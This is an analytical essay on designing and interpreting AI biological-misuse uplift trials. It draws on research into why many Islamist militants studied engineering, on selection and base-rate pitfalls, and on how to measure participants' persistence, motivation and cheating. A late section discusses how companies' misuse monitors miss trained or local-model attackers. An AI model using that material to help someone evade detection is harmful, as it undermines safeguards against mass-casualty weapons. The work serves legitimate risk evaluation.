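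Their best data come from a 1984 survey of American academics. Among the men, 46 per cent of engineers were both religious and conservative, a larger share than in any other field. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, engineers' odds of being both were seven times those of social scientists. The ranking of subjects was the same among students in their first four semesters, which suggests that people with these views choose engineering rather than acquire the views through training. In a survey covering 16 mostly Western countries, 13.9 per cent of people in engineering jobs were both religious and right-wing, compared with the 9.4 per cent expected if the two traits were unrelated.

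This evidence is indirect. American professors in 1984 are an odd proxy for Egyptian militants, and the need for closure is only a conjecture in the 2009 article, which didn't measure it in any militant. The Saudi engineers are also hard to explain, since they presumably had much the same mindset. The article's explanation is that the mindset leads to violence mainly where careers are blocked. That fits the Middle Eastern cases, but in the West the explanation has to rely on the mindset alone.

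Comparing ideologies gives more support to the idea that engineers are drawn to order and hierarchy. If they are, they should also appear in right-wing groups but not in left-wing ones. The book tests this on records of about 4,000 people, by Sakurai's count. Gambetta and Hertog report in *Engineers of jihad* that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent. The 2009 article found almost no engineers in Germany's Red Army Faction or Italy's Red Brigades. Six of the 29 German and Austrian right-wing extremists known to have had higher education were engineers, as were four of seven on the American far right.

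These right-wing numbers are tiny, and the left-wing pattern has exceptions. Engineers were common in left-wing groups in Turkey and Iran in the 1970s, which the book attributes to conditions in those countries. The share of women in each group may also explain part of the contrast, because engineering is a heavily male subject. Every left-wing group had a larger share of women than any right-wing or Islamist group, according to a figure that *Insight Turkey* quotes from the book.

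### Friends and technical recruits

In the interview *This new book explains why so many Islamist extremists have studied engineering*, the political scientist Henry Farrell raises two simpler explanations. One is that members recruit their friends, so if a few founders happened to be engineers, they would have brought in others from the same faculty. This probably did happen within groups, but it can't easily explain why engineers were common in four clusters that grew up separately: North Africans, South-East Asians, Palestinians and international Arab jihadists. Recruitment through friends does make the evidence less precise than it looks, because 178 people who recruited one another are not 178 independent cases.

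The other explanation is that groups want people who can build bombs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of a talk by Hertog, calls this the conventional wisdom. If this explanation were true, uplift studies would have a good reason to recruit people with technical training, because groups would already have selected for that training.

Gambetta and Hertog found little evidence that terrorist groups recruit engineers for their technical skills. Groups usually leave bomb-making to a few specialists, so they don't need many engineers. In Hamas, many engineers held senior management posts with no technical duties. Members of the Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA were mostly poorly educated and working-class, but these groups were not obviously less destructive than those with more engineers. Skill matters more when a group assigns tasks for a particular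 operation. For example, three of the four pilots on 11 September were engineers.

The 2009 article also cites one piece of contrary evidence, a British intelligence dossier that described campus recruiters looking for people with "technical and professional qualifications", particularly in engineering and computing. According to the article, such recruiters may have wanted people who were bright but unlikely to challenge authority. They may also simply have wanted the skills. If so, technical recruitment could explain some of the engineers in Britain, but not those in management posts in Gaza.

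### What the critics say

A reviewer of *Engineers of Jihad* in *Reading Religion* objects that the book builds a great deal of theory on one correlation and pays too little attention to religion. The first complaint is partly right, because nobody tested the members' personalities. But *Engineers of Jihad* also uses the correlation to predict where engineers should be rare, and the results for Saudi Arabia and most left-wing groups fit the prediction.

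Cherif notes that the book seems to ignore the Islamic State. Sakurai explains that it deliberately excludes large groups that held territory, including the Islamic State, the Taliban and Boko Haram, because it treats them as a different kind of organisation. This exclusion is reasonable in a study of small clandestine groups, but it is a serious limitation for research on chemical weapons, because the Islamic State was behind one of the main surges in their use.

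The choice of comparison group is another difficulty. Lee's *Who Becomes a Terrorist?* (2011) points out that people with more money and education are more active in politics of every kind, so comparing terrorists with the whole population doesn't separate who becomes political from who, among the politically active, turns to violence. In records of the Bengali independence movement, violent activists were better educated than the general population but less educated than non-violent activists. The 2009 article partly meets this objection by using non-violent Islamists as a comparison group, and engineers still stand out in that comparison.

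### Recruiters choose from a larger pool

Members of a terrorist group can be better educated than its sympathisers because recruiters turn people away. Bueno De Mesquita (2005), in *The Quality of Terror*, modelled this process mathematically. In the model, people with little education or ability are the most likely to volunteer, and the organisation then screens the volunteers for quality. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2012), in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, explain that able people are less likely to volunteer because they can usually earn a good living and would give up more by joining. When jobs disappear, more of them volunteer and recruiters can choose from stronger candidates.

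An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Graduates make up 20 per cent of a population but only 10 per cent of a group's 1,000 volunteers. The group accepts one in five of the graduates and one in 50 of the others, so it takes 20 graduates and 18 non-graduates, and more than half of its members are graduates. A researcher who saw only the members might conclude that education draws people into terrorism, although graduates in this population are less than half as likely as others to volunteer.

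Benmelech and colleagues tested the idea on 157 Palestinian suicide attackers from 2000 to 2006. About 20 per cent had some academic education, compared with 8 per cent of Palestinians in general. Attackers tended to be older, better educated and more experienced in places and periods of higher unemployment, as the model predicts. This finding is a correlation, and the attackers' records can't show whom the recruiters rejected.

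Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, cite interviews that bear more directly on recruitment. A relief worker spoke to nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates in the late 1990s, and a Hamas leader complained of "hordes of young men" asking to be sent on suicide missions. Groups generally rejected minors, sole breadwinners and married men with family responsibilities. Krueger and Malečková suggest that recruiters may value education as a sign of commitment as well as ability.

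Krueger and Malečková's own data show a smaller difference in education than one might expect. They compared 129 Hezbollah fighters who died between 1982 and 1994 with Lebanese people of similar age. Among the 78 fighters whose schooling is known, 47 per cent had reached at least secondary school, compared with 38 per cent of the population, but only 14 per cent had gone to university, compared with 15 per cent. The fighters were younger on average, so comparing people of the same age would make them look better educated relative to the population. In the analysis of the whole country, however, the link between education and membership was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age and region, and they call their findings suggestive.

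Screening for ability can explain why a group has many graduates, but not why it has more engineers than doctors, since both are able. Explaining that difference still requires something like the mindset that Gambetta and Hertog propose.

Because recruiters screen applicants, the sample in a study of an organised group should resemble the people they accept, who may be more capable than the typical sympathiser. If AI could supply some of the ability that recruiters look for, they could accept less capable applicants, and records of past members would become a worse guide to future ones.

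### Many terrorists may be engineers, but hardly any engineers are terrorists

People easily confuse the share of terrorists who are engineers with the share of engineers who are terrorists. Bayes' rule connects the two:

Share of engineers who are militants = (share of militants who are engineers) × (share of population who are militants) ÷ (share of population who are engineers)

A hypothetical country has a million young men, of whom 2 per cent are engineers. Three in 10,000 of the men are militants, which is Krueger and Malečková's estimate for Hezbollah in the relevant age group, and 20 per cent of the militants are engineers.

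| | Militants | Not militants | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | 60 | 19,940 | 20,000 |
| Others | 240 | 979,760 | 980,000 |
| Total | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

The rule gives 0.20 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.02 = 0.003, so only three engineers in a thousand are militants, though that is about 12 times the rate among everyone else. The figure would be far lower for most terrorist groups, because Hezbollah was an unusually large movement. One of the authors' own estimates, published in The Independent, was that a Muslim engineer's chance of becoming a violent Islamist is "minuscule", though two to four times that of other graduates.

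A researcher who wants a sample to resemble terrorists needs to know what share of terrorists are engineers. That share can guide how many engineers to recruit, but matching it doesn't make the recruits any more like terrorists in other ways. The share of engineers who are terrorists is a different number, and it is far too small for police to find terrorists by watching engineers. In the invented country, 100 randomly chosen engineers would include a militant less than a third of the time.

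The right share of engineers also depends on who else is in the study. If the sample is meant to represent all members of a group like those in the book, about 19 per cent should be engineers, and many of the other participants should have no degree. If all the participants are students and represent only the members who went to university, the share should be about 45 per cent.

Even a badly mismatched sample may give nearly the right answer. For two types of person, the error in the average uplift is:

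Error = (engineers' share of the sample − their share of the target) × (uplift for engineers − uplift for others)

Suppose engineers are 5 per cent of the sample and 20 per cent of the target population, and a model adds 10 percentage points to their chance of success and 5 points to everyone else's. The study would understate the average uplift by 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points. Matching participants' degrees to those of terrorists is therefore worth the effort only if uplift differs greatly by field of study.

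### Does an engineering degree help with biology?

In *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog define engineering broadly enough to include people who studied mechanical engineering, industrial electronics, computer science and urban planning. Few of those courses would teach someone to keep cells alive or recognise a contaminated sample. If Danzig was right that biology needs a hands-on feel, an urban planner would start with little advantage over a historian.

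Engineers may be better at other parts of a project, such as keeping records, repairing equipment or writing code. They may also ask a model more precise questions. The Boston trial included some engineers, but Hong and colleagues did not test whether the engineers gained more than other beginners.

The supposed mindset might matter more than the training. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may accept a model's first confident answer without checking it. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by giving participants a questionnaire on the need for closure before the trial.

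Medicine, pharmacology and the natural sciences are more relevant to biological work than most engineering. In the 2009 sample, 23 of the 178 people whose field of study is known (13 per cent) had studied one of these subjects, and some of those 23 may have studied physics. A biology study that copied the educational mix of these groups would consist largely of engineers, religious scholars and people without degrees, most of whom would be complete beginners in a laboratory.

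### Lone actors and people who want unusual weapons

If Bueno De Mesquita is right about who volunteers, people who act alone should on average be less able than those a group has accepted, because nobody has screened out the weaker candidates. But his model is about people who volunteer for an organisation, and a lone actor may never have wanted to join one. *Engineers of Jihad* includes one possible "lone wolf", an underemployed electronic engineer who tried to bomb an army barracks in Milan in 2009, but one case can't establish a pattern.

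The two proposed causes don't apply equally well to lone actors. Blocked careers could embitter someone who acts alone as easily as someone who joins a group, but a liking for hierarchy and a strict social order seems more likely to lead a person into an organisation. Most of the lone actors in START's records of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases had criminal motives, so an explanation based on the appeal of Islamist or right-wing ideas doesn't apply to them.

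People who seek these weapons also seem to have studied different subjects. Among those whose training START could establish, the most common field is medicine, not engineering. The two sets of records also overlap little. Gambetta and Hertog counted violent Islamists regardless of the weapons they used, which were nearly always conventional, and left out the Islamic State. In their main sample, the men with known birth dates were born in 1968 on average, so most of them finished their education long before anyone could ask a chatbot for help.

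## How can a study be designed or read with the gap in mind?

Volunteers differ from attackers in several ways that don't all bias an estimate of uplift in the same direction, so a reader can't correct a result by raising it a little to be safe. An organiser of the Boston trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, concedes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does outside them.

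The table gives the most likely error for each difference. "Understates" means that attackers would gain more from a model than the volunteers did.

| Difference | Effect on performance | Likely error in measured uplift | Evidence about uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Large | Understates for trained attackers, who can catch a model's mistakes; may overstate for people with less education than the volunteers | Weak: the Boston trial mostly compared beginners with each other |
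| Self-selection | Probably small | Overstates slightly, if volunteers are better at questioning wrong answers | Weak: one study found this trait in student volunteers, but they had no AI model |
| Intent | Small on laboratory tasks, possibly large on plans | Little error on laboratory tasks; either direction on plans | Indirect: tests of offenders and research on role-play |
| Persistence | Large | Understates if the model removes a barrier; overstates for very long plots if it only saves time | Weak: attendance and speed in the Boston trial |
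| Risk tolerance | Unclear | Unclear | Very weak: offenders were not consistently bolder than students, and none had a model |
| Resources | Large | Understates for attackers who can afford only a few attempts; overstates for those who can't get essential equipment | No experiment, only arithmetic |
| Secrecy | Probably moderate | Overstates if attackers avoid or distrust the model; understates if they have nobody else to ask | Very weak: no uplift study has tested it |

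None of this evidence is strong, and the errors can offset each other. Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 10 points. If attackers work longer than the trial's participants and this doubles the benefit, their average uplift is 20 points. If half of them never use the model for fear of being reported, it is 5 points. If both are true, it is 10 points, and the trial's estimate is correct by accident.

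### What practitioners say about recruitment

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026; also published as the RAND working paper *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which six concerned biology and seven were at least partly about misuse by an attacker. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Most recruited convenience samples through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach.

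The interviews give little insight into the companies' own trials. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 who agreed worked for an AI company.

Interviewees described two obstacles to recruitment. Some people are too expensive, so one study of legal work used law students instead of practising lawyers. Others, such as attackers, can't be recruited at any price. Paskov and colleagues nevertheless class recruitment as a familiar problem that standard remedies can still largely handle. That seems true of lawyers but not of attackers. A medical researcher who tests a drug on unusually healthy patients can later recruit sicker ones, but a misuse researcher can't recruit real attackers.

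The three remedies that the paper lists for recruitment support this doubt. The first is to compare people who already have access to a gradually released product with people who are still waiting. The users would include any attackers, but attacks are so rare that the comparison would almost certainly find nothing. The second is to simulate participants with AI, but checking the simulation would require data on real attackers. The third is to adjust the results statistically after the trial, which fails when the sample contains nobody like the people of interest.

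Paskov and colleagues are more worried about participants' skill with AI, for which they think the standard remedies fall short. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Researchers can measure this skill at the start of a study, spread it evenly across the groups or give everyone training.

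Each choice suits a different question. Another interviewee pointed out that studies measure how well people use AI now, while a company about to release a model needs to know how well people will use it over the next few years. Training participants brings a study closer to answering the company's question. The Boston participants' four hours of training were probably too few, since many of them never uploaded an image.

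### Choosing participants and measuring their traits

Researchers first need to decide which actor class the study should represent. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that this choice should also determine the equipment, since a lone actor with little money would not have expensive software or a large computer. Each study then covers only one class, so a company with separate thresholds for novices and for expert teams needs at least two studies. Publishing a detailed profile may also reveal which scenario officials fear most. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company gives sensitive details of any kind to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

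Researchers can then recruit for traits that may change uplift, instead of accepting whoever answers the advertisement. In the earlier invented example, only 5 per cent of the 200 students were persistent, so the reweighted estimate for attackers had an interval from −15 to +53 points. If the researchers had recruited 100 persistent people and 100 others, the interval would have run from about +8 to +31 points. But finding 100 persistent people at that rate would have meant screening about 2,000 volunteers. Amazon's study attracted that many registrations, so this is feasible for a large company.

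Researchers can safely select participants for persistence and patience, but not for hostility. No ethics board should approve a study that recruits people with violent fantasies and teaches them to grow cells, even though its participants would resemble malicious actors more closely than those in any existing study.

Practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted recommend recording participants' education, scientific background, experience with AI, and cognitive or behavioural traits. Researchers should measure traits such as persistence before assigning anyone to a group, because access to a model may change how long a person keeps trying. To measure persistence, they could give applicants a dull puzzle and let them quit at any time. To measure risk tolerance, they could offer a choice between a certain payment and a gamble. Both tests are cheap, but half an hour with a puzzle may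 be a poor predictor of who would persist for a year.

Questions about past crimes or the wish to hurt people carry more risk. Leaked answers could harm a participant, and an applicant might disclose a real plan. Researchers would need to decide beforehand when they would break confidentiality, and to explain this to applicants.

### Time, help and money

A longer trial would show whether a model removes barriers or only saves time. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. Its 153 participants had a total of about 24,000 hours of laboratory time, which would come to about $0.5 million at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. At the same pace, a 34-week trial would need about 101,000 hours and $2 million in wages, more than the full cost of the original.

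Companies would also have to wait for the result, and they typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week Boston study. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, for models whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release. This would not work for a model that anyone can download and keep.

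A cheaper option is to extend the trial for only some of the participants, chosen at random before it begins. If the researchers instead kept whoever was still making progress in the eighth week, the model would have influenced who stayed, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Even so, extra months of lab work give beginners real laboratory skills, which limits how long such a trial should run.

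Researchers could also let both groups ask other people for help, as an attacker with a cover story might. The model would still be the only planned difference. However, strangers on a forum might reply with text from a chatbot, and they would not have agreed to take part in an experiment. Advisers who know about the study would avoid both problems, but researchers would have to pay them for their time, and the study would be somewhat less realistic.

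Limited resources are easier to imitate. A researcher can give each participant a budget for materials, which costs less than supplying them freely. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest providing incomplete or mislabelled supplies, a problem that people without the model might struggle to diagnose. Mislabelling deceives the participants, so an ethics board would need to approve it, and it is acceptable only if no combination of the materials on the bench could be dangerous.

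Motivation is the hardest condition to match. McCaslin and colleagues recommend paying participants an hourly wage suited to their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. A better design would randomly assign both access to the model and the size of the bonus, which would show whether motivation changes uplift. Like any comparison between subgroups, this would take about four times as many people as measuring the overall effect.

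Larger bonuses may tempt the control group to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues mention in a footnote. Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, and a model helps those who use it secretly as much as anyone else. If a fifth of the control group cheats, the measured uplift will be 16 points, and if a larger bonus raises that share to two fifths, it will be 12. The researchers might conclude that motivated people gain less from AI, when the larger bonus had only led more of the control group to cheat.

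Interviewees suggested locked-down laptops and an amnesty after the trial for people who admit to cheating. Researchers could then exclude those people, but that would remove rule-breakers from the control group while leaving them in the treatment group. It is safer to keep everyone and divide the measured effect by the difference in model use between the groups, which in the first case gives 16 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 20 points. This correction is only accurate if people answer honestly and cheaters gain as much from the model as everyone else.

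### What to disclose

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, and they apply to tests in which a model answers questions by itself. For uplift studies there is only provisional guidance in an appendix, based on interviews with people who have run them. It asks developers to:

- state which traits they wanted in their sample, and how they defined a word such as "novice"
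- describe how they recruited participants, along with their age, education and previous experience of chemistry or biology
- explore how a convenience sample may have affected the result
- make clear which effects the study was large enough to detect.

A company could follow this advice without reporting anything about participants' persistence, attitudes to risk or motive. The guidance mentions behavioural traits as useful data to collect, but its reporting recommendations cover only background and experience. Adding at least one measure of persistence would be an easy improvement.

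Current reports often omit basic details. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that the documents companies publish with a new model often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Without knowing how long people worked, a reader can't judge how persistence might have changed the result.

Reporting results by subgroup would let outsiders apply their own assumptions about attackers. The analysis takes almost no extra work once the data exist, but the groups quickly become small. Splitting the 153 Boston participants by three yes-or-no traits would produce eight groups averaging 19 people, with fewer than ten in each arm. Small groups can also make participants identifiable. In a study of ten employees at one laboratory, colleagues might recognise someone from age and job alone. Paskov and colleagues'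 interviewees favoured tiered access, in which more trusted readers see more detail.

Reweighting requires assuming a mix of attackers, and a company could choose the mix that gives the most reassuring answer. It should publish its assumptions before it sees the data and report the result as a range. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends that researchers specify what further evidence they would need before extending a result to other people. For a student sample, that evidence might come from a second trial with older adults who have no degree.

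Collecting forecasts before the results come in also helps readers. The Boston trial's organisers did this, and the models helped less than most biology experts and experienced forecasters had expected. Without those forecasts, people could easily have claimed afterwards that everyone had expected the students to fail. Researchers could also ask specialists beforehand how much more or less a given kind of attacker would gain from the models than the volunteers would.

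### Novices or people with training?

Critics say that novice trials test the wrong people. Those with training know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner than novices. By the time a novice can complete a difficult procedure with AI, a graduate stuck on one step may have been getting useful help for a year or more. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed will learn of the risk late.

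Gupta and colleagues reply that most safety frameworks are about actors whom a model newly enables. This fits the wording of several frameworks, but they treat "newly enabled" as if it meant "untrained". The leader of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had doctoral training and still failed, so a model that supplied what he lacked would have newly enabled him.

The better argument for novices is that there are so many of them. For a given type of person, the expected number of extra successful attacks is:

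Extra successes = number of attackers × uplift

In a hypothetical country of 200 million adults, one adult in a million wants to kill on a large scale, regardless of education. That makes 200 people, but we would expect only 0.4 of them to be among the country's 400,000 trained biologists. A model that raised these biologists' chance of success by 20 percentage points would add 0.08 expected successes, while one that raised the novices' chance by a tenth of a point would add 0.2. Novices account for more of the added risk unless the biologists' chance of success rises by at least 500 times as much.

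However, no trial could detect an uplift of a tenth of a point. If the uplift for novices is really zero, as it may be for the hardest tasks, trained people account for all the added risk. The calculation also assumes that training and the wish to kill are unrelated, but a group can seek out specialists, as Aum did. It also leaves out the possibility that a trained attacker could cause far more deaths than a novice.

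Novices and trained people are therefore both worth testing, for different purposes. Trials with novices answer the question posed in most frameworks, and the Boston result is useful partly because it showed how seldom beginners succeed unaided. Trials with trained people would give earlier warning. Graduate scientists working outside their own field would be a sensible group to start with, since they are easier to recruit than weapons specialists and closer to the people Aum relied on.

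METR's post calls for researchers to begin piloting studies of experts now, and warns that these studies will be much harder to run. Experts are scarce, success is difficult to define when the task is original research, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also vary more than beginners, so two small groups may differ by chance. One solution is to have each expert do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with the model and one without, with half of them starting with the model. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, 25 experts in this design give the same precision as 100 split between two groups. The drawback is that experts who start with the model can use what they learned from it in the task without it.

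Ethical limits are tighter for studies of specialists than for studies of novices, because a trial that helped a team of specialists design something new and dangerous would create the hazard it was meant to measure. Such studies can use only harmless stand-ins, and governments may have to supervise them.

### Checking the assumptions against real misuse

AI companies can read the conversations of users they ban, and they sometimes publish accounts of the misuse they detect. Researchers could use these records to test assumptions that they can't test with historical cases, because the people in the records had access to a model. The records could show whether people who seek harmful help write like beginners or graduates, how long they persist, and whether they check the model's answers.

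Amazon's participants had 6,829 conversations with the model, containing 27,766 prompts and responses in all. To compare volunteers with malicious actors directly, a company could have specialists read a sample of these conversations alongside some from banned accounts, without telling them which were which. If the specialists could easily tell the two apart, researchers could use the differences they relied on to see where the volunteers were unrealistic. If they couldn't, the volunteer sample would look more credible, at least for the way people ask questions.

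But records of misuse over-represent people who are easy to catch. Someone who states a violent aim is easier to notice than someone whose questions look like coursework, and a person who runs a model on their own computer never appears in a company's records. Suppose that half of the attackers using a chatbot are novices and half are trained, and that the company catches 40 per cent of the novices but only 10 per cent of the trained. Novices would then make up 80 per cent of the recorded cases. A company that set its actor class by those records would recruit students and wrongly conclude that they represented its attackers well.

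The company could partly correct for this by estimating its detection rates. It could ask testers with different levels of training to pose as attackers and count how many its monitors notice. In the example, dividing each group's recorded cases by its detection rate would recover the even split. The correction fails for any kind of attacker the monitors never catch, and testers may not behave like real attackers.

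Being caught by a company's monitoring doesn't prove that a user meant harm, because novelists, students and people making tasteless jokes may ask alarming questions too. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they may prefer the ones that make their monitoring look good.

The nuclear part of Amazon's study shows how much undetected cases can matter. Gupta and colleagues set their threshold for successful smuggling from 23 known thefts or rogue transfers of high-threat nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, which leaves a possible success rate of about 17 per cent. The list would not include a theft that nobody noticed, and such a theft would probably have succeeded. If there were ten such thefts and all of them succeeded, the rate would rise to 14 in 33, or 42 per cent.
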